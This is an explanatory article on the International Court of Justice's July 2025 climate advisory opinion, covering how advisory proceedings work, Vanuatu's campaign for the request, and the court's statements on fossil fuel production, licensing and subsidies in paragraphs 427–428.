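# The International Court of Justice's 2025 Climate Opinion: Its Use Against Fossil Fuel Production and as a Model for AI

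## What is an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice?

An advisory opinion is the answer of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, to a legal question from a UN body entitled to ask one. Unlike a judgment, it is not binding. In its opinion of 23 July 2025, the ICJ said that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, including through fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies, may be an internationally wrongful act (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025, para. 427). The opinion still matters to producer states (those that extract fossil fuels, or license or subsidise their extraction) because the judges were describing law that they believe already binds those states.

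The court sits in the Peace Palace in The Hague. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its 15 judges for nine-year terms. The court took 195 cases, 30 of them advisory, between its opening in 1946 and July 2025, according to *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025), a briefing from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation.

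### Why a dispute needs consent and advice does not

Most of the court's work is contentious cases, which are disputes between states that have consented to its jurisdiction and which end in a binding judgment. Under Article 34 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the treaty that sets out the court's powers, only states may be parties to a case. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute, but this does not mean it has agreed to be sued. The ICJ's guide for the public lists three ways a state can agree. It can sign a special agreement with its opponent to bring one particular dispute. It can join one of the more than 300 treaties with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the court. Or it can declare in advance that it accepts the court's jurisdiction toward any other state that has done the same, often with reservations that exclude certain subjects.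 A government that wants to sue another over its emissions needs the other's consent in one of these forms.

The Court can decide a dispute between states only with their consent, because sovereign states are free to choose how they settle disputes. A state that consents must comply with the judgment, as UN members undertake to do in Article 94 of the Charter. Under Article 59 of the Court's Statute, a judgment binds only the parties, and only in that case.

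Advisory proceedings have no claimant or defendant, and a state cannot stop them by withholding consent. The court explained why in *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950). The treaties those states signed after the Second World War guaranteed human rights and provided for commissions to settle disputes about them. When several of the Allied powers accused the three governments of violations, the three refused to appoint their commissioners. The General Assembly asked the court whether they were obliged to, and all three objected that no court could take up a dispute without their agreement. The judges replied that the objection confused advisory proceedings with contentious cases, which do depend on consent. An advisory opinion is not binding, and it goes to the UN body that asked, to help that body decide what to do, so no state can prevent it.

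That reasoning has never satisfied everyone. One worry is that when an international organisation asks for advice, a state that never agreed to a trial in effect gets one. Burton (2019) traces this worry about "backdoor" compulsory adjudication to the court's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. The Permanent Court took the worry seriously in 1923, when it declined to give an opinion on a dispute between Finland and the Soviet Union over Eastern Carelia. The Soviet Union, which was outside the League of Nations, had refused to take part. The judges declined because an answer would have come close to deciding the dispute and because they could not establish the facts without hearing both sides.

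The present court has treated Eastern Carelia as an exception and has never applied it. Crespi Reghizzi (2021) observes that from the peace treaties opinion to the one on the Chagos Archipelago, which Britain had separated from Mauritius, the court always proceeded even without the consent of the states in dispute. Sparks (2022) finds this inconsistent. The missing consent of a third state can bar the court from proceeding in a contentious case, but the court gives advisory opinions without the consent of states whose legal interests are at stake, even though they are in much the same position.

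The court's standard reply, that an opinion binds nobody, is weaker than it looks because governments and other judges use advisory opinions as guides to the law. A state is therefore worse off when the court describes its conduct as unlawful, even if the court orders nothing. The climate request mostly avoided this difficulty because it named no state. The judges wrote more than once that they would not determine the responsibility of any particular state or group of states, and that such a finding would need a separate case on its own facts.

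### From a question to an opinion

Under Article 96 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the court for an opinion on any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies may do so with the General Assembly's authorisation, but only on legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. Owada (2011), in *Speech by H.E. Judge Hisashi Owada*, counted 21 bodies with the right to ask. He was then the court's president but spoke in a personal capacity. The court had given 26 opinions by then, 16 at the request of the General Assembly and one at the request of the Security Council. Their subjects included the pay of UN staff, nuclear weapons and Kosovo's declaration of independence. The words "any legal question" would not exclude legal questions about artificial intelligence.

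A request must be in writing and state the exact question. The court's registrar notifies every state entitled to appear. States, and international organisations that the court admits, file written statements, comment on one another's and speak at public hearings. In the climate proceedings, the court admitted both the Alliance of Small Island States and OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Campaign groups may also send in statements, but these stay outside the case file and count only as published material that a state may cite. The judges can also seek expert help, and before the climate hearings they met a group of authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

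Before answering a request, the court decides whether it has jurisdiction and then whether it should give an opinion. It has jurisdiction if the body making the request is authorized to do so and the question is a "legal question". The climate request clearly met the second condition. In resolution 77/276, the General Assembly asked what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what legal consequences follow for states that have caused significant harm. Unclear wording would not have prevented the court from answering, since it can interpret or reformulate a question. A question can also be legal even if it involves science or politics. The judges called climate change an existential problem for the whole planet and said that law could play only a limited part in solving it, but they still answered the legal part of the question.

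The second check is the court's discretion. Under Article 65 of the Statute the court "may" give an opinion, and it has always read that word as leaving it free to refuse, so that it can't be made to do something unfit for a court. But it will refuse only for "compelling reasons", because answering is its contribution to the work of the UN. According to Owada, as of 2011 Eastern Carelia was the only case in which either the court or its predecessor had refused for reasons of this kind.

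States have given other reasons for the court to decline a request. When the General Assembly asked about Kosovo, some argued that the question belonged to the Security Council, which had been dealing with Kosovo for a decade. The court answered the question and said that the motives of the states behind a request are irrelevant. In the climate proceedings, one participant argued that the court would be making law by answering. The judges disagreed and decided unanimously to reply. They noted that 132 states had co-sponsored the request and that the General Assembly had adopted it without a vote.

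### What binds, if the opinion does not

An advisory opinion is not binding, even on the body that requested it. States can agree beforehand to treat an opinion as decisive, as they did in a convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, but Owada was clear that the opinion itself remains advisory even then. Otherwise, according to the ICJ's guide, the requesting body usually decides what effect to give the opinion. A state does not break international law merely by ignoring an opinion.

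A state that ignores an advisory opinion may well break the law that the court described. *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, rightly distinguishes the opinion, which is not binding, from the legal principles that the court clarified in it, which are. Those principles come from treaties and custom, and would be just as binding if nobody had asked the court about them.

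Although the court's advisory opinions are not binding, they tend to have a lasting influence on the law. In 1951 the court advised on when a state may join the Genocide Convention while opting out of part of it. It said that such a reservation must be compatible with the convention's object and purpose, and states later wrote that test into the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court said that states must ensure that activities under their jurisdiction and control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control. Its 2025 climate opinion relied heavily on that passage to show that the same duty covers the climate.

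A government can still argue that the court has misread the law. It defies no order by doing so, because the court has issued no judgment against it. But in any later dispute, it would have to persuade judges, perhaps the same ones, that the whole court was wrong.

The court is limited too, since it may only state the law as it exists. When one participant feared that it would legislate, the court answered that it "states the existing law and does not legislate". Elsewhere in the United Nations text, it repeated an older formula, that a court cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". The world has no parliament, so the legislator here means states themselves, which make law through the treaties they sign and the practices they accept as law.

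In practice, this limit is less strict than it sounds. The court also said that stating the law sometimes means specifying a rule's scope and noting how it is developing. In the climate opinion, for example, participants generally agreed that states have a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, but some argued that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, not a global, cumulative process like climate change. The judges held that the duty does apply to climate change. This could be seen as either reading an old rule correctly or stretching it, and the line between the two is not sharp. But the court cannot create a duty where no rule exists. For a new subject, a great deal therefore depends on which general rules already exist and how broadly their wording can be read.

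### The legal terms, by way of a smelter

The oldest example of the duty is the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. In 1941, the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, where clear and convincing evidence shows the injury. A similar case today might involve a privately owned smelter near a border whose smoke is killing crops on the other side.

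The neighbour's lawyers would look first for a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it. If the two countries have one on air pollution, it applies. If they have none, the lawyers can still rely on customary international law, which consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. One of these rules, the duty to prevent, requires a state to keep activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the environment. The duty begins when there is a risk of such harm, so the government must act before the pollution kills any crops. The risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

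Dead fields do not prove a breach, though, because the standard is due diligence, which concerns what a state did with the means at its disposal. Relevant steps include limiting fumes, sending inspectors, having the risk assessed and warning the neighbour. A government that did what it reasonably could has probably kept its duty, even if a filter failed and caused harm. It has probably breached that duty if it issued the permit without asking about smoke, or had good rules that nobody enforced. States must take more care when the danger is greater or they have greater means. Under the precautionary approach, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay measures against a serious or irreversible threat. For the climate, the court called the due diligence standard "stringent".

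Next comes attribution, which in law means treating an act or omission as a state's own. The ministry that granted the permit is an organ of the state, so its decisions count as the state's decisions. The company is not, and its smoke does not become the state's act just because it rose from the state's soil. What the neighbour can attribute to the government is its own failure to regulate. (Climate scientists use "attribution" for something else, the estimation of how much various causes contributed to a change or an event, and the court took care to keep the two apart.)

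An internationally wrongful act is an act or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. In the example, the wrongful act is the careless permit or the missing inspection. The court does not include damage in the definition, but damage matters when the neighbour asks for compensation and has to link its losses to the breach.

Climate harm comes from emissions all over the world, and it may be hard to say what share belongs to any one state. The judges held that the duty to prevent harm still applies, because many activities together can create a risk of significant harm, even if some of them would be insignificant alone. They also stressed that the wrongful act is breaching an obligation to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, not emitting the gases in itself.

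### Where companies come in

All the duties that the court described are duties of states. It has no jurisdiction over corporations, whether as claimants or defendants, and, as Chatham House notes, it stopped short of creating direct obligations for businesses under international law. Some participants had argued that states cannot be held responsible for what private firms emit. In the United Nations text, the court replies with reasoning similar to that of the smelter case. A state must regulate private actors as a matter of due diligence, and it is responsible for its own failure if it does not take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit their emissions. An oil company with a new exploration licence therefore owes nothing under the opinion, but the government that granted the licence may have to justify it.

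## How did Vanuatu bring climate change before the court?

Palau, another Pacific island state, tried first but failed. On 22 September 2011 its president, Johnson Toribiong, asked the UN General Assembly to seek an urgent advisory opinion on what states must do to stop their greenhouse gases from damaging other states. The lack of progress at the UN climate conferences of 2009 and 2010 had frustrated Toribiong, according to Third World Network, a Malaysia-based research and advocacy organisation. The Marshall Islands joined the effort.

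Palau's ambassador to the UN, Stuart Beck, already knew how to get climate change onto the assembly's agenda, because Palau had helped to pass a resolution in 2009 on the security risks of a warming climate. In *Inside the System, Outside the Box*, Beck and Burleson (2014) describe the resolution and the court campaign as ways of using established UN bodies to bypass the stalled climate negotiations and so restart them.

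By November 2012, 33 countries supported the request, including Germany, Ireland and Switzerland. That was about one in six of the UN's members, and Palau never gathered the majority it needed. According to a news report that Beck and Burleson cite, small islands feared that the United States and China would punish them by cutting off aid, which may be one reason others held back. Toribiong's successor, Tommy Remengesau, admitted that the big emitters were also "the whole foundation of the United Nations".

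Even if Palau had succeeded, it might have received only a narrow answer. In its draft, which Third World Network quotes, Palau asked about a state's duties over activities "that emit greenhouse gases" and seriously damage another state, or play a substantial part in damaging it. This is a larger version of the smelter case, in which smoke from one country caused damage in another. The wording fits poorly with an oil field whose output is burned abroad, because most of the emissions occur outside the producing country. Palau also did not ask what a state would owe after a breach.

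### Twenty-seven students and a government

The idea came back in 2019, when 27 students from the University of the South Pacific in Fiji founded Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change. *ICJ* (2025), an explainer from the climate news site Carbon Brief, describes how they set out to persuade the leaders of the Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main political organisation, to take climate change to the court, and how they joined forces with youth groups elsewhere in 2020. The students came from places where it was getting harder to grow food and saltwater was seeping into drinking water, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026).

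Neither students nor a single state can ask the court for an opinion, so the students needed a government willing to work for years to collect support in the General Assembly. Vanuatu took this on, and in September 2021 its prime minister, Bob Loughman, announced the plan to the assembly, warning that the climate crisis was escaping the control of individual governments. The final questions were much broader than the subject at that stage, which was the right of present and future generations to protection from climate change, as the legal news service JURIST reported in *Vanuatu seeks ICJ advisory opinion on climate rights* (2021).

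Vanuatu first won the unanimous endorsement of the Pacific Islands Forum's 18 members, then sent diplomats to governments in Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. A core group of 18 states drafted the request. Courthouse News, a legal news service, describes the group as running "from Liechtenstein to Costa Rica". It also included Singapore, Germany and Bangladesh. Bangladesh had once tried to get its own request through the UN General Assembly.

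Loughman's successor, Alatoi Ishmael Kalsakau, told the assembly when he introduced the resolution that the core group had argued over the question at length before showing a draft to other UN members in November 2022 (UN meeting record, *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Requesting International Court of Justice Provide Advisory Opinion*). Three rounds of consultation on the draft followed. The resolution had 105 sponsors when it went before the assembly and 132 when the assembly adopted it on 29 March 2023.

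### What the drafters put in and left out

Resolution 77/276 contains two questions. Question (a) is what international law requires states to do to protect the climate system and the rest of the environment from human greenhouse gas emissions, for the sake of other states and of present and future generations. Question (b) is what legal consequences those obligations carry for states that "by their acts and omissions" have caused significant harm. It covers two groups of victims. The first is states that are injured, specially affected or particularly vulnerable, especially small islands. The second is peoples and individuals, including those not yet born.

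"Acts and omissions" is broader than "activities that emit". A government acts when it licenses a coal mine and omits to act when it leaves a power company unregulated, even though it burns nothing itself in either case. The judges read the request this broadly. In the United Nations text of the opinion, they say the relevant conduct covers everything states do or fail to do that leads to emissions harming the climate, not only conduct that directly results in emissions. This includes production as well as consumption, and what states do or fail to do about private actors under their jurisdiction. The judges also relied on the broad term "climate system" and on what most of the participants who addressed the point had told them. The wording of the request therefore didn't settle the matter alone, but it allowed an answer about producer states that would have been much harder to reach under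 Palau's draft.

The drafters also opened with a list of law to which the court should have "particular regard". It names the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main human rights covenants, the UN's framework convention on climate change, the Paris Agreement and the convention on the law of the sea. It also includes several general duties, among them due diligence and the prevention of significant environmental harm. By listing human rights and general duties beside the climate treaties, the core group made it harder to argue that the assembly had asked about the treaties alone. Saudi Arabia later urged the court to disregard the list. The judges had already concluded from the unqualified words "under international law" that the assembly wanted an answer based on the whole of international law, and they treated the list as confirming this.

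Neither question names a state, which made the resolution easier to support but limited the court's answer. At the hearings, Vanuatu asked the court to affirm that the conduct of the large emitting states had breached international law. The judges declined because the assembly had not asked them to judge particular states, and doing so could raise hard questions about causation and shares of the harm.

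Other phrases had less effect than the drafters may have hoped. The mention of small islands brought them no special remedies, because the rules on state responsibility are the same for every injured state. The request also mentioned peoples and individuals, but the court said their ability to bring a claim depends on the particular treaty. The preamble referred to the conduct of states "over time", which might have invited a ruling on historical emissions, but the judges left the question of when the obligations began to future cases about particular states.

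Still, the court, which sometimes reformulates the questions it receives, found no need to do so here. That is a good result for a text that so many governments had to accept.

### Why nobody forced a vote

The United States' representative told the assembly that diplomacy was the best way to tackle the climate crisis, and that a judicial process, especially on so broad a question, might not help. International Intrigue, a newsletter on world affairs, quotes the American view that going to court "will likely accentuate disagreements". According to Vanuatu, China did not answer a request to co-sponsor the resolution. Neither country sponsored the resolution or blocked it. There was no vote, so Courthouse News was wrong to report that both abstained.

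Either could have demanded a vote, but neither did, most likely because they would have lost. The 132 co-sponsors were more than two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, so a vote would only have shown how isolated the opponents were, weeks after two category 4 cyclones had struck Vanuatu.

Governments also risked little by allowing the question to go to the court, because the opinion would not be binding and they could all argue before the judges. The European Union stressed that the text did not prejudge whether any breach had occurred. Saudi Arabia, also speaking for Iraq, joined the consensus while pointing to the options available within the climate agreements. Iran complained that the drafters had ignored its proposal to ask about circumstances that excuse a state from acting, but it did not call for a vote either.

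Some of the governments that had agreed to the question did not like the court's answer. Eight states, including the United States, Saudi Arabia and Iran, voted against when the assembly welcomed the opinion in May 2026, according to United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024), a case study that has since been updated.

### Ninety-one statements and ten days of hearings

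The proceedings had the highest participation of any before the court, and some island states, such as Barbados and Micronesia, appeared there for the first time. Published figures differ slightly, and the court's own record is the best source. The court received 88 written statements on time and accepted late ones from Nepal, Burkina Faso and The Gambia, for the usual total of 91. Five Nordic countries shared one statement, so this is not a count of states. The court then received 62 comments on the statements by the deadline and a late one from Ghana. The judges heard 96 states and 11 international organisations from 2 to 13 December 2024, according to *International Court of Justice Hearings on the Obligations of States* (2024), a report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental talks. Four judges asked questions at the end of the hearings, including one from Judge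 Cleveland on fossil fuel production. The court counted 67 written replies, while Carbon Brief reports 65.

The case moved slowly, partly because its supporters asked for more time. The first deadline for written statements was 20 October 2023. Vanuatu and 14 other states asked for an extension, as did Chile and a commission of small island states. Kiribati, Nauru, the Pacific Community and the African Union made further requests. The president of the court extended the deadline twice, finally to 22 March 2024, and later extended the deadline for comments as well. Countries asked for more time even though they were calling climate change an emergency, because a small foreign ministry has few lawyers and a weak submission would have done more damage than a few months' delay.

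The main argument was over which law applied. Some states said that only the climate treaties did. This is a claim of *lex specialis*, the principle that a specific rule can displace a general one on the same subject. Saudi Arabia made the claim in its purest form, saying that states' rights and obligations came exclusively from the framework convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief places China, the United Kingdom and the European Union on the same side. They argued that the treaties were a careful compromise, which the court should not upset by adding duties from other law.

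Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, and governments agreed in 2015 that the agreement's article on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation. If no other law applied, a state that followed the agreed procedures would face little risk from a claim for damages. If general international law also applied, the state would have to meet the customary duty to prevent harm and could owe reparation for breaching it.

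Vanuatu, appearing jointly with the Melanesian Spearhead Group, a regional organisation, argued that general international law applied, as did most participants. Antigua and Barbuda cited the court's own view that states do not give up an important customary rule by silence; they must clearly show that they intend to. It argued that nothing in the climate treaties showed such an intention.

Several states took positions in between. South Africa treated the treaties as central and would have applied the general rules on state responsibility only where a state had not followed the treaties' compliance procedures. Germany called the framework convention and the Paris Agreement decisive, and denied any legal duty to pay compensation under the Paris Agreement. But it accepted that a country that left the agreement would still have customary obligations, above all a duty to cooperate. Germany had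 helped to draft the request, but it still argued for a cautious answer.

Before the court, high-emitting countries, both rich and emerging, argued for fewer obligations, while vulnerable countries with low emissions argued for more. Carbon Brief observes that this differed from the usual split at climate talks between developed and developing countries.

The judges agreed with the vulnerable countries that customary law, the law of the sea and human rights law apply alongside the climate treaties, though the treaties remain the principal instruments on the subject. They said a specific rule displaces a general one only if the two actually conflict or if states evidently intended the specific rule to exclude the general one. They found no conflict. They also found no such intention, because the preambles of the framework convention and the Paris Agreement refer to other rules, and the states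 that negotiated them could have excluded the general law if they had wanted to.

### Two requests that needed fewer votes

While Vanuatu was collecting co-sponsors, other governments put climate questions to two more international courts. Neither route required a majority of the world's states.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea hears disputes under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The convention does not expressly let the full tribunal give advisory opinions, but the tribunal's own rules allow them if another treaty related to the convention's purposes provides for a request. In 2015 the judges relied on those rules to answer a request from a West African fisheries commission, although several states objected that the tribunal had no power to do so.

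On 31 October 2021, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu signed a treaty creating the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law. The treaty allowed the commission to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion. Palau and Vanuatu were among the states that later joined. The commission sent its request in December 2022, before the General Assembly had adopted Vanuatu's request to the International Court of Justice. On 21 May 2024, the tribunal replied that states must prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from greenhouse gas emissions.

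Chile and Colombia could request an advisory opinion more easily because they already had the right to ask for one. Article 64 of the American Convention on Human Rights lets any member of the Organization of American States consult the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about the convention and other human rights treaties that apply in the region. In January 2023, the two governments asked the court what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. The court delivered its opinion on 3 July 2025, twenty days before the International Court of Justice delivered its own.

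These routes were quicker to open, but each led to a court with a narrower remit. One court interprets the law of the sea, and the other interprets human rights law in the Americas. Only the General Assembly or the Security Council could ask the International Court of Justice about climate change under the whole of international law, and a few islands could not do that by signing a treaty among themselves. Still, the requests reinforced one another. The commission took part in the proceedings in The Hague, and the judges there cited the tribunal's opinion when they called the standard of due diligence for protecting the climate "stringent".

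### Why it worked the second time

Vanuatu's campaign had a sympathetic small state as sponsor, a question that accused no one, and good lawyers. Palau had all three in 2012 and did not succeed, so they cannot fully explain Vanuatu's success. Palau's draft also named no country, and Michael Gerrard, a climate law professor at Columbia University, advised its campaign. These features were probably still necessary, since a large emitter could hardly have led the request and a question about American or Chinese emissions would have met fierce opposition.

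The climate situation was part of what had changed by 2023. Axios' *What an International Court of Justice climate ruling could do* (2023) points to a decade of extreme weather, increasingly urgent science, and emissions that kept rising after the Paris Agreement. Before 2015, a government could still say that the negotiations deserved a chance to produce a treaty. By 2023, the treaty existed and was falling short. Gerrard told Axios that "the time was right" and called it "an astonishing feat" for a group of Pacific law students to have got the question so far.

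Vanuatu also slowly built a coalition, starting with the Forum. This may have eased the fear of losing aid that had weakened Palau's campaign, because no donor can easily cut off aid to 132 countries, some of them donors themselves. Vanuatu's legal team at the hearings included professors from Cambridge and Amsterdam, and a lawyer from a Pacific firm in Guam. Cynthia Houniuhi of Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change addressed the judges alongside them on the first morning, five years after the students had organised and thirteen years after Toribiong's speech.

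## What did the court say about producing, licensing and subsidising fossil fuels?

The General Assembly asked the court about greenhouse gas emissions. Its request did not mention oil, coal or gas, and Hailes (2026) points out in *Fossil fuel abolition in international law and arbitration* that it did not refer to an energy transition either. Everything in the opinion about fossil fuel production came from the hearings and the judges' own reading of the question.

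This was new, because governments had long treated extraction as a domestic matter. Under the principle of permanent sovereignty over natural resources, which the General Assembly set out in a 1962 resolution, a state may freely exploit the oil or coal in its territory. At the 1972 Stockholm environment conference, states accepted that this right came with a duty to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment elsewhere. But according to Hailes, lawyers disagreed until 2025 about whether that duty applied to greenhouse gases.

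Climate negotiators addressed fossil fuels late and cautiously. In Glasgow in 2021 they recognised a need to phase down "unabated" coal power and phase out "inefficient" fossil fuel subsidies. Two years later they called on states to transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems. According to van Asselt and Rao in *ICJ Advisory Opinion Fossil Fuel Feuds in The Hague*, neither the climate treaties nor these decisions specify what a producer state must do. A government could cut emissions from its own cars and power stations, license a new oil field for export, and claim to have met its obligations.

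### A question on the last afternoon

On 13 December 2024, the last day of the hearings, World Health Organization head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told the judges that fossil fuels still supplied 80 per cent of the world's primary energy. He attributed this partly to government subsidies of more than $600 billion a year and called for a rapid and equitable phase-out.

After the last speaker finished, Judge Sarah Cleveland noted that several participants had raised fossil fuel production, including subsidies. She invited any participant to say what specific obligations, "if any", international law places on states "within whose jurisdiction fossil fuels are produced" to protect the climate. The International Court of Justice's *Verbatim Record* (2024) gives the deadline for written replies as 20 December, one week later. The court planned no round of comments on the replies, so governments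 had no formal chance to rebut one another's.

Large producers such as Saudi Arabia, Russia and Canada replied, as did Kiribati, the African Union and the Commission of Small Island States. Van Asselt and Rao sort the answers into three groups. Several major producers were among those who said that international law contains no specific obligations of this kind. Small islands and other vulnerable countries said that such obligations exist and that some states had already breached them. Some European and Latin American governments accepted the need to move away from fossil fuels but wanted each country to choose its own route and timetable.

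In the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Can the International Court of Justice Finally Declare Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, a lawyer who had acted as counsel for Kiribati called the question before the court an invitation to bring fossil fuel production, and state funding for it, under international environmental law.

### How production came within the inquiry

Most of the participants who answered Judge Cleveland's question said that the obligations cover continuing fossil fuel production, licensing and subsidies, and do not fall only on consumers and end users. These replies helped the judges in paragraph 94 of the opinion, where they read the request broadly and rejected some states' argument that only activities that directly release greenhouse gases should count.

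In paragraph 95, which also covers private actors, the judges said that such a broad scope suited a problem as large as climate change. They then declined to set any territorial limit. The inquiry therefore covers both mining coal in one country and burning it in a power station in another.

Jones (2025), in *What does the International Court of Justice ruling mean*, cites paragraph 94 for the proposition that states' legal obligations can cover "production, licensing and subsidizing". Those words come from the judges' summary of participants' submissions, which the judges cited to confirm how they understood the question. At that point they had settled what they would examine, but had not yet found that states had any obligations concerning those activities.

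### Paragraph 427

The judges returned to fossil fuels more than 300 paragraphs later, when they reached the legal consequences of a breach. Paragraph 427 opens with an old rule that the conduct of any organ of a state counts as the state's own act. In a widely quoted sentence, the judges then wrote that a state's failure "to take appropriate action to protect the climate system" from greenhouse gases "may constitute an internationally wrongful act" attributable to it. After the words "including through", they listed four examples: producing fossil fuels, consuming them, licensing exploration for them and subsidising them.

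The court said that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate, including through fossil fuel production, consumption, exploration licences and subsidies, may be an internationally wrongful act. Many summaries leave out the failure. A group of UN experts, in a statement carried by ReliefWeb, praised the court for saying that these activities may themselves be wrongful, and Carbon Brief and Jones shortened the sentence in the same way. Under the court's wording, a state that pumps oil while taking all the action the law requires of it has breached no obligation. How much action is "appropriate" depends on due diligence, which the court had covered in its answer to question (a).

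The court's four examples also include fossil fuel consumption. Every state consumes fossil fuels, so if each activity were wrongful in itself, every state would be in breach, which the judges can hardly have meant.

"Including through" is harder to interpret, because granting a licence is an act, and it is odd to describe an act as a way of failing to act. The judges may have meant that the licence can itself be the failure, because a state taking appropriate action would have refused it. Or they may have meant that licensing is one of the areas in which a state can fail, for example by granting licences without first assessing their effects on the climate. A government that wants to keep granting licences, with better assessments, would much prefer the second reading. The English wording allows both, but the French text is authoritative, so the English preposition is not a sound basis for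 a legal argument. The word "including" does show that the four examples are not a complete list. A state-built export terminal, for instance, could raise the same issue.

The court's mention of exploration licences is striking because exploration comes so early. A company with a licence may find nothing, and any oil it does find will usually not be burned for years. By including these licences, the judges accepted that a state can breach its obligations before any fuel is extracted. This fits the duty to prevent, which begins with a risk of significant harm. It also weakens a licensing ministry's possible defence that it only allowed a company to look for oil.

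The court referred to "fossil fuel subsidies" without the qualifier "inefficient", which the negotiators in Glasgow had used and which lets a government defend almost any subsidy as efficient. Calling a subsidy efficient therefore does not take it outside the paragraph, though a subsidy is wrongful only if it forms part of a failure to take appropriate action.

Lawyers for producer states will rely on the word "may", which does limit what the court said, though less than one might think. In paragraph 409 the judges wrote, without a "may", that a state which does not exercise due diligence to prevent significant harm "commits an internationally wrongful act". So the word casts no doubt on whether a breach has consequences, but it leaves open whether a given licence, subsidy or oil field involves one. The judges could not have settled the question for particular activities in these proceedings,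 because they had decided not to rule on the responsibility of any particular state.

In the next sentence, the court says that the wrong is the breach, "not the emission of GHGs per se", which helps producer states somewhat. If emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, extracting the fuel that will later emit them can hardly be unlawful in itself either.

Yet the same sentence weakens the defence that exporters have most often relied on, which is that the country where the fuel is burned is responsible for the emissions. Exporters could have kept that defence if the court had treated the emissions themselves as the wrong. Instead, the court defined the wrong as a state's failure to meet its own obligations. If a ministry in an exporting country signs a licence without first doing what due diligence requires, that country is responsible for the failure, even if the fuel is burned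 abroad.

### Private oil companies

Private companies do much of the drilling, and under paragraph 428, a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them. In support of this rule, the court cited its earlier judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, which militants seized in 1979. In that case, it held Iran responsible from the start for failing to protect the embassy, without treating the first attack as Iran's own act. The court also cited *Pulp Mills*, its 2010 judgment in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a mill on a shared river. It had said there that due diligence requires a state to adopt rules and enforce them vigilantly.

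The state must limit "the quantity of emissions caused by private actors under its jurisdiction", and what this requires of a producer state depends heavily on the meaning of "caused". An oil company plainly causes the emissions from its rigs and from the gas it flares. It is less clear whether it also causes downstream emissions, the gases released when a customer burns the fuel. Jones puts these at about 75 per cent of the emissions associated with a barrel of oil.

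Paragraph 428 does not settle whether the duty to regulate covers downstream emissions, which come from burning the fuel, or only emissions from extraction. If the duty covers only extraction, a producer state could meet it by electrifying platforms and banning flaring while output continued to grow. The broad scope that the judges adopted in paragraph 94 supports counting downstream emissions. So do their statements on environmental impact assessments, which, according to van Asselt and Rao, must take such emissions into account.

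Neither paragraph deals with national oil companies. These companies are not ministries, whose acts are always the state's, or ordinary private actors. Their omission is a considerable gap for some of the largest producer states.

### Are producers on notice?

Both sides can argue over the significance of where paragraph 427 appears in the opinion. It is in a subsection on attribution, where the judges were answering participants who thought the rules on state responsibility were too hard to apply to climate change. These participants had pointed out that emitting greenhouse gases is not wrongful as such, and that so many states both cause and suffer the harm that attribution might be impossible. Others had replied that attribution was not difficult, because the laws and decisions a state uses to promote fossil fuel production are plainly its own conduct.

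The passage is also missing from the operative clause, the numbered conclusions at the end on which the judges vote. These conclusions cover the climate treaties, the duty to prevent, the law of the sea, human rights and the consequences of a breach, but do not contain the words "fossil fuel". The judges were unanimous about the operative clause and took no separate vote on paragraph 427, although Hailes describes the court's statements on fossil fuels as "unanimous guidance" and Carbon Brief attributes them to a unanimous decision. The paragraph is still part of the court's reasoning and carries the authority of the whole court, unlike the views of a single judge.

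Some commentators give the opinion a strong reading. IISD's *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States’ Climate Obligations* says the court has put producer states "on notice" and concludes that any expansion of production now carries greater legal risk. Foster (2025), a law professor at the University of Auckland, takes the duty of due diligence to include action on production as well as consumption.

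Hailes, who assisted counsel for one of the states in the proceedings, goes further and finds in the opinion a "nascent presumption" that expanding oil, gas and coal is unlawful. Burning fossil fuels is the main cause of warming, and the court included their production in its inquiry. It also held states to a stringent standard of due diligence, measured against the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and confirmed that falling short of that standard has legal consequences. Hailes combines this with a finding by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that existing fossil fuel infrastructure, without further abatement, will emit more than the 1.5°C goal allows. On this reasoning, a new field is very hard to justify. A January 2026 article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, went further still and argued that approving any new fossil fuel project is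 incompatible with states' duties.

The best support for the strong reading is that the judges chose to name these activities although the assembly had not mentioned them. One judge asked about them, the participants answered, and the court then used them to illustrate how a state might commit an internationally wrongful act. Paragraph 447 also supports this reading. There the judges said that a state in breach may have to revoke the "administrative, legislative and other measures" that constitute the wrongful act. They evidently thought that such a measure could itself be the wrong. Because a licence is an administrative measure, this makes it easier to take paragraph 427 to mean that granting one could be a wrongful act.

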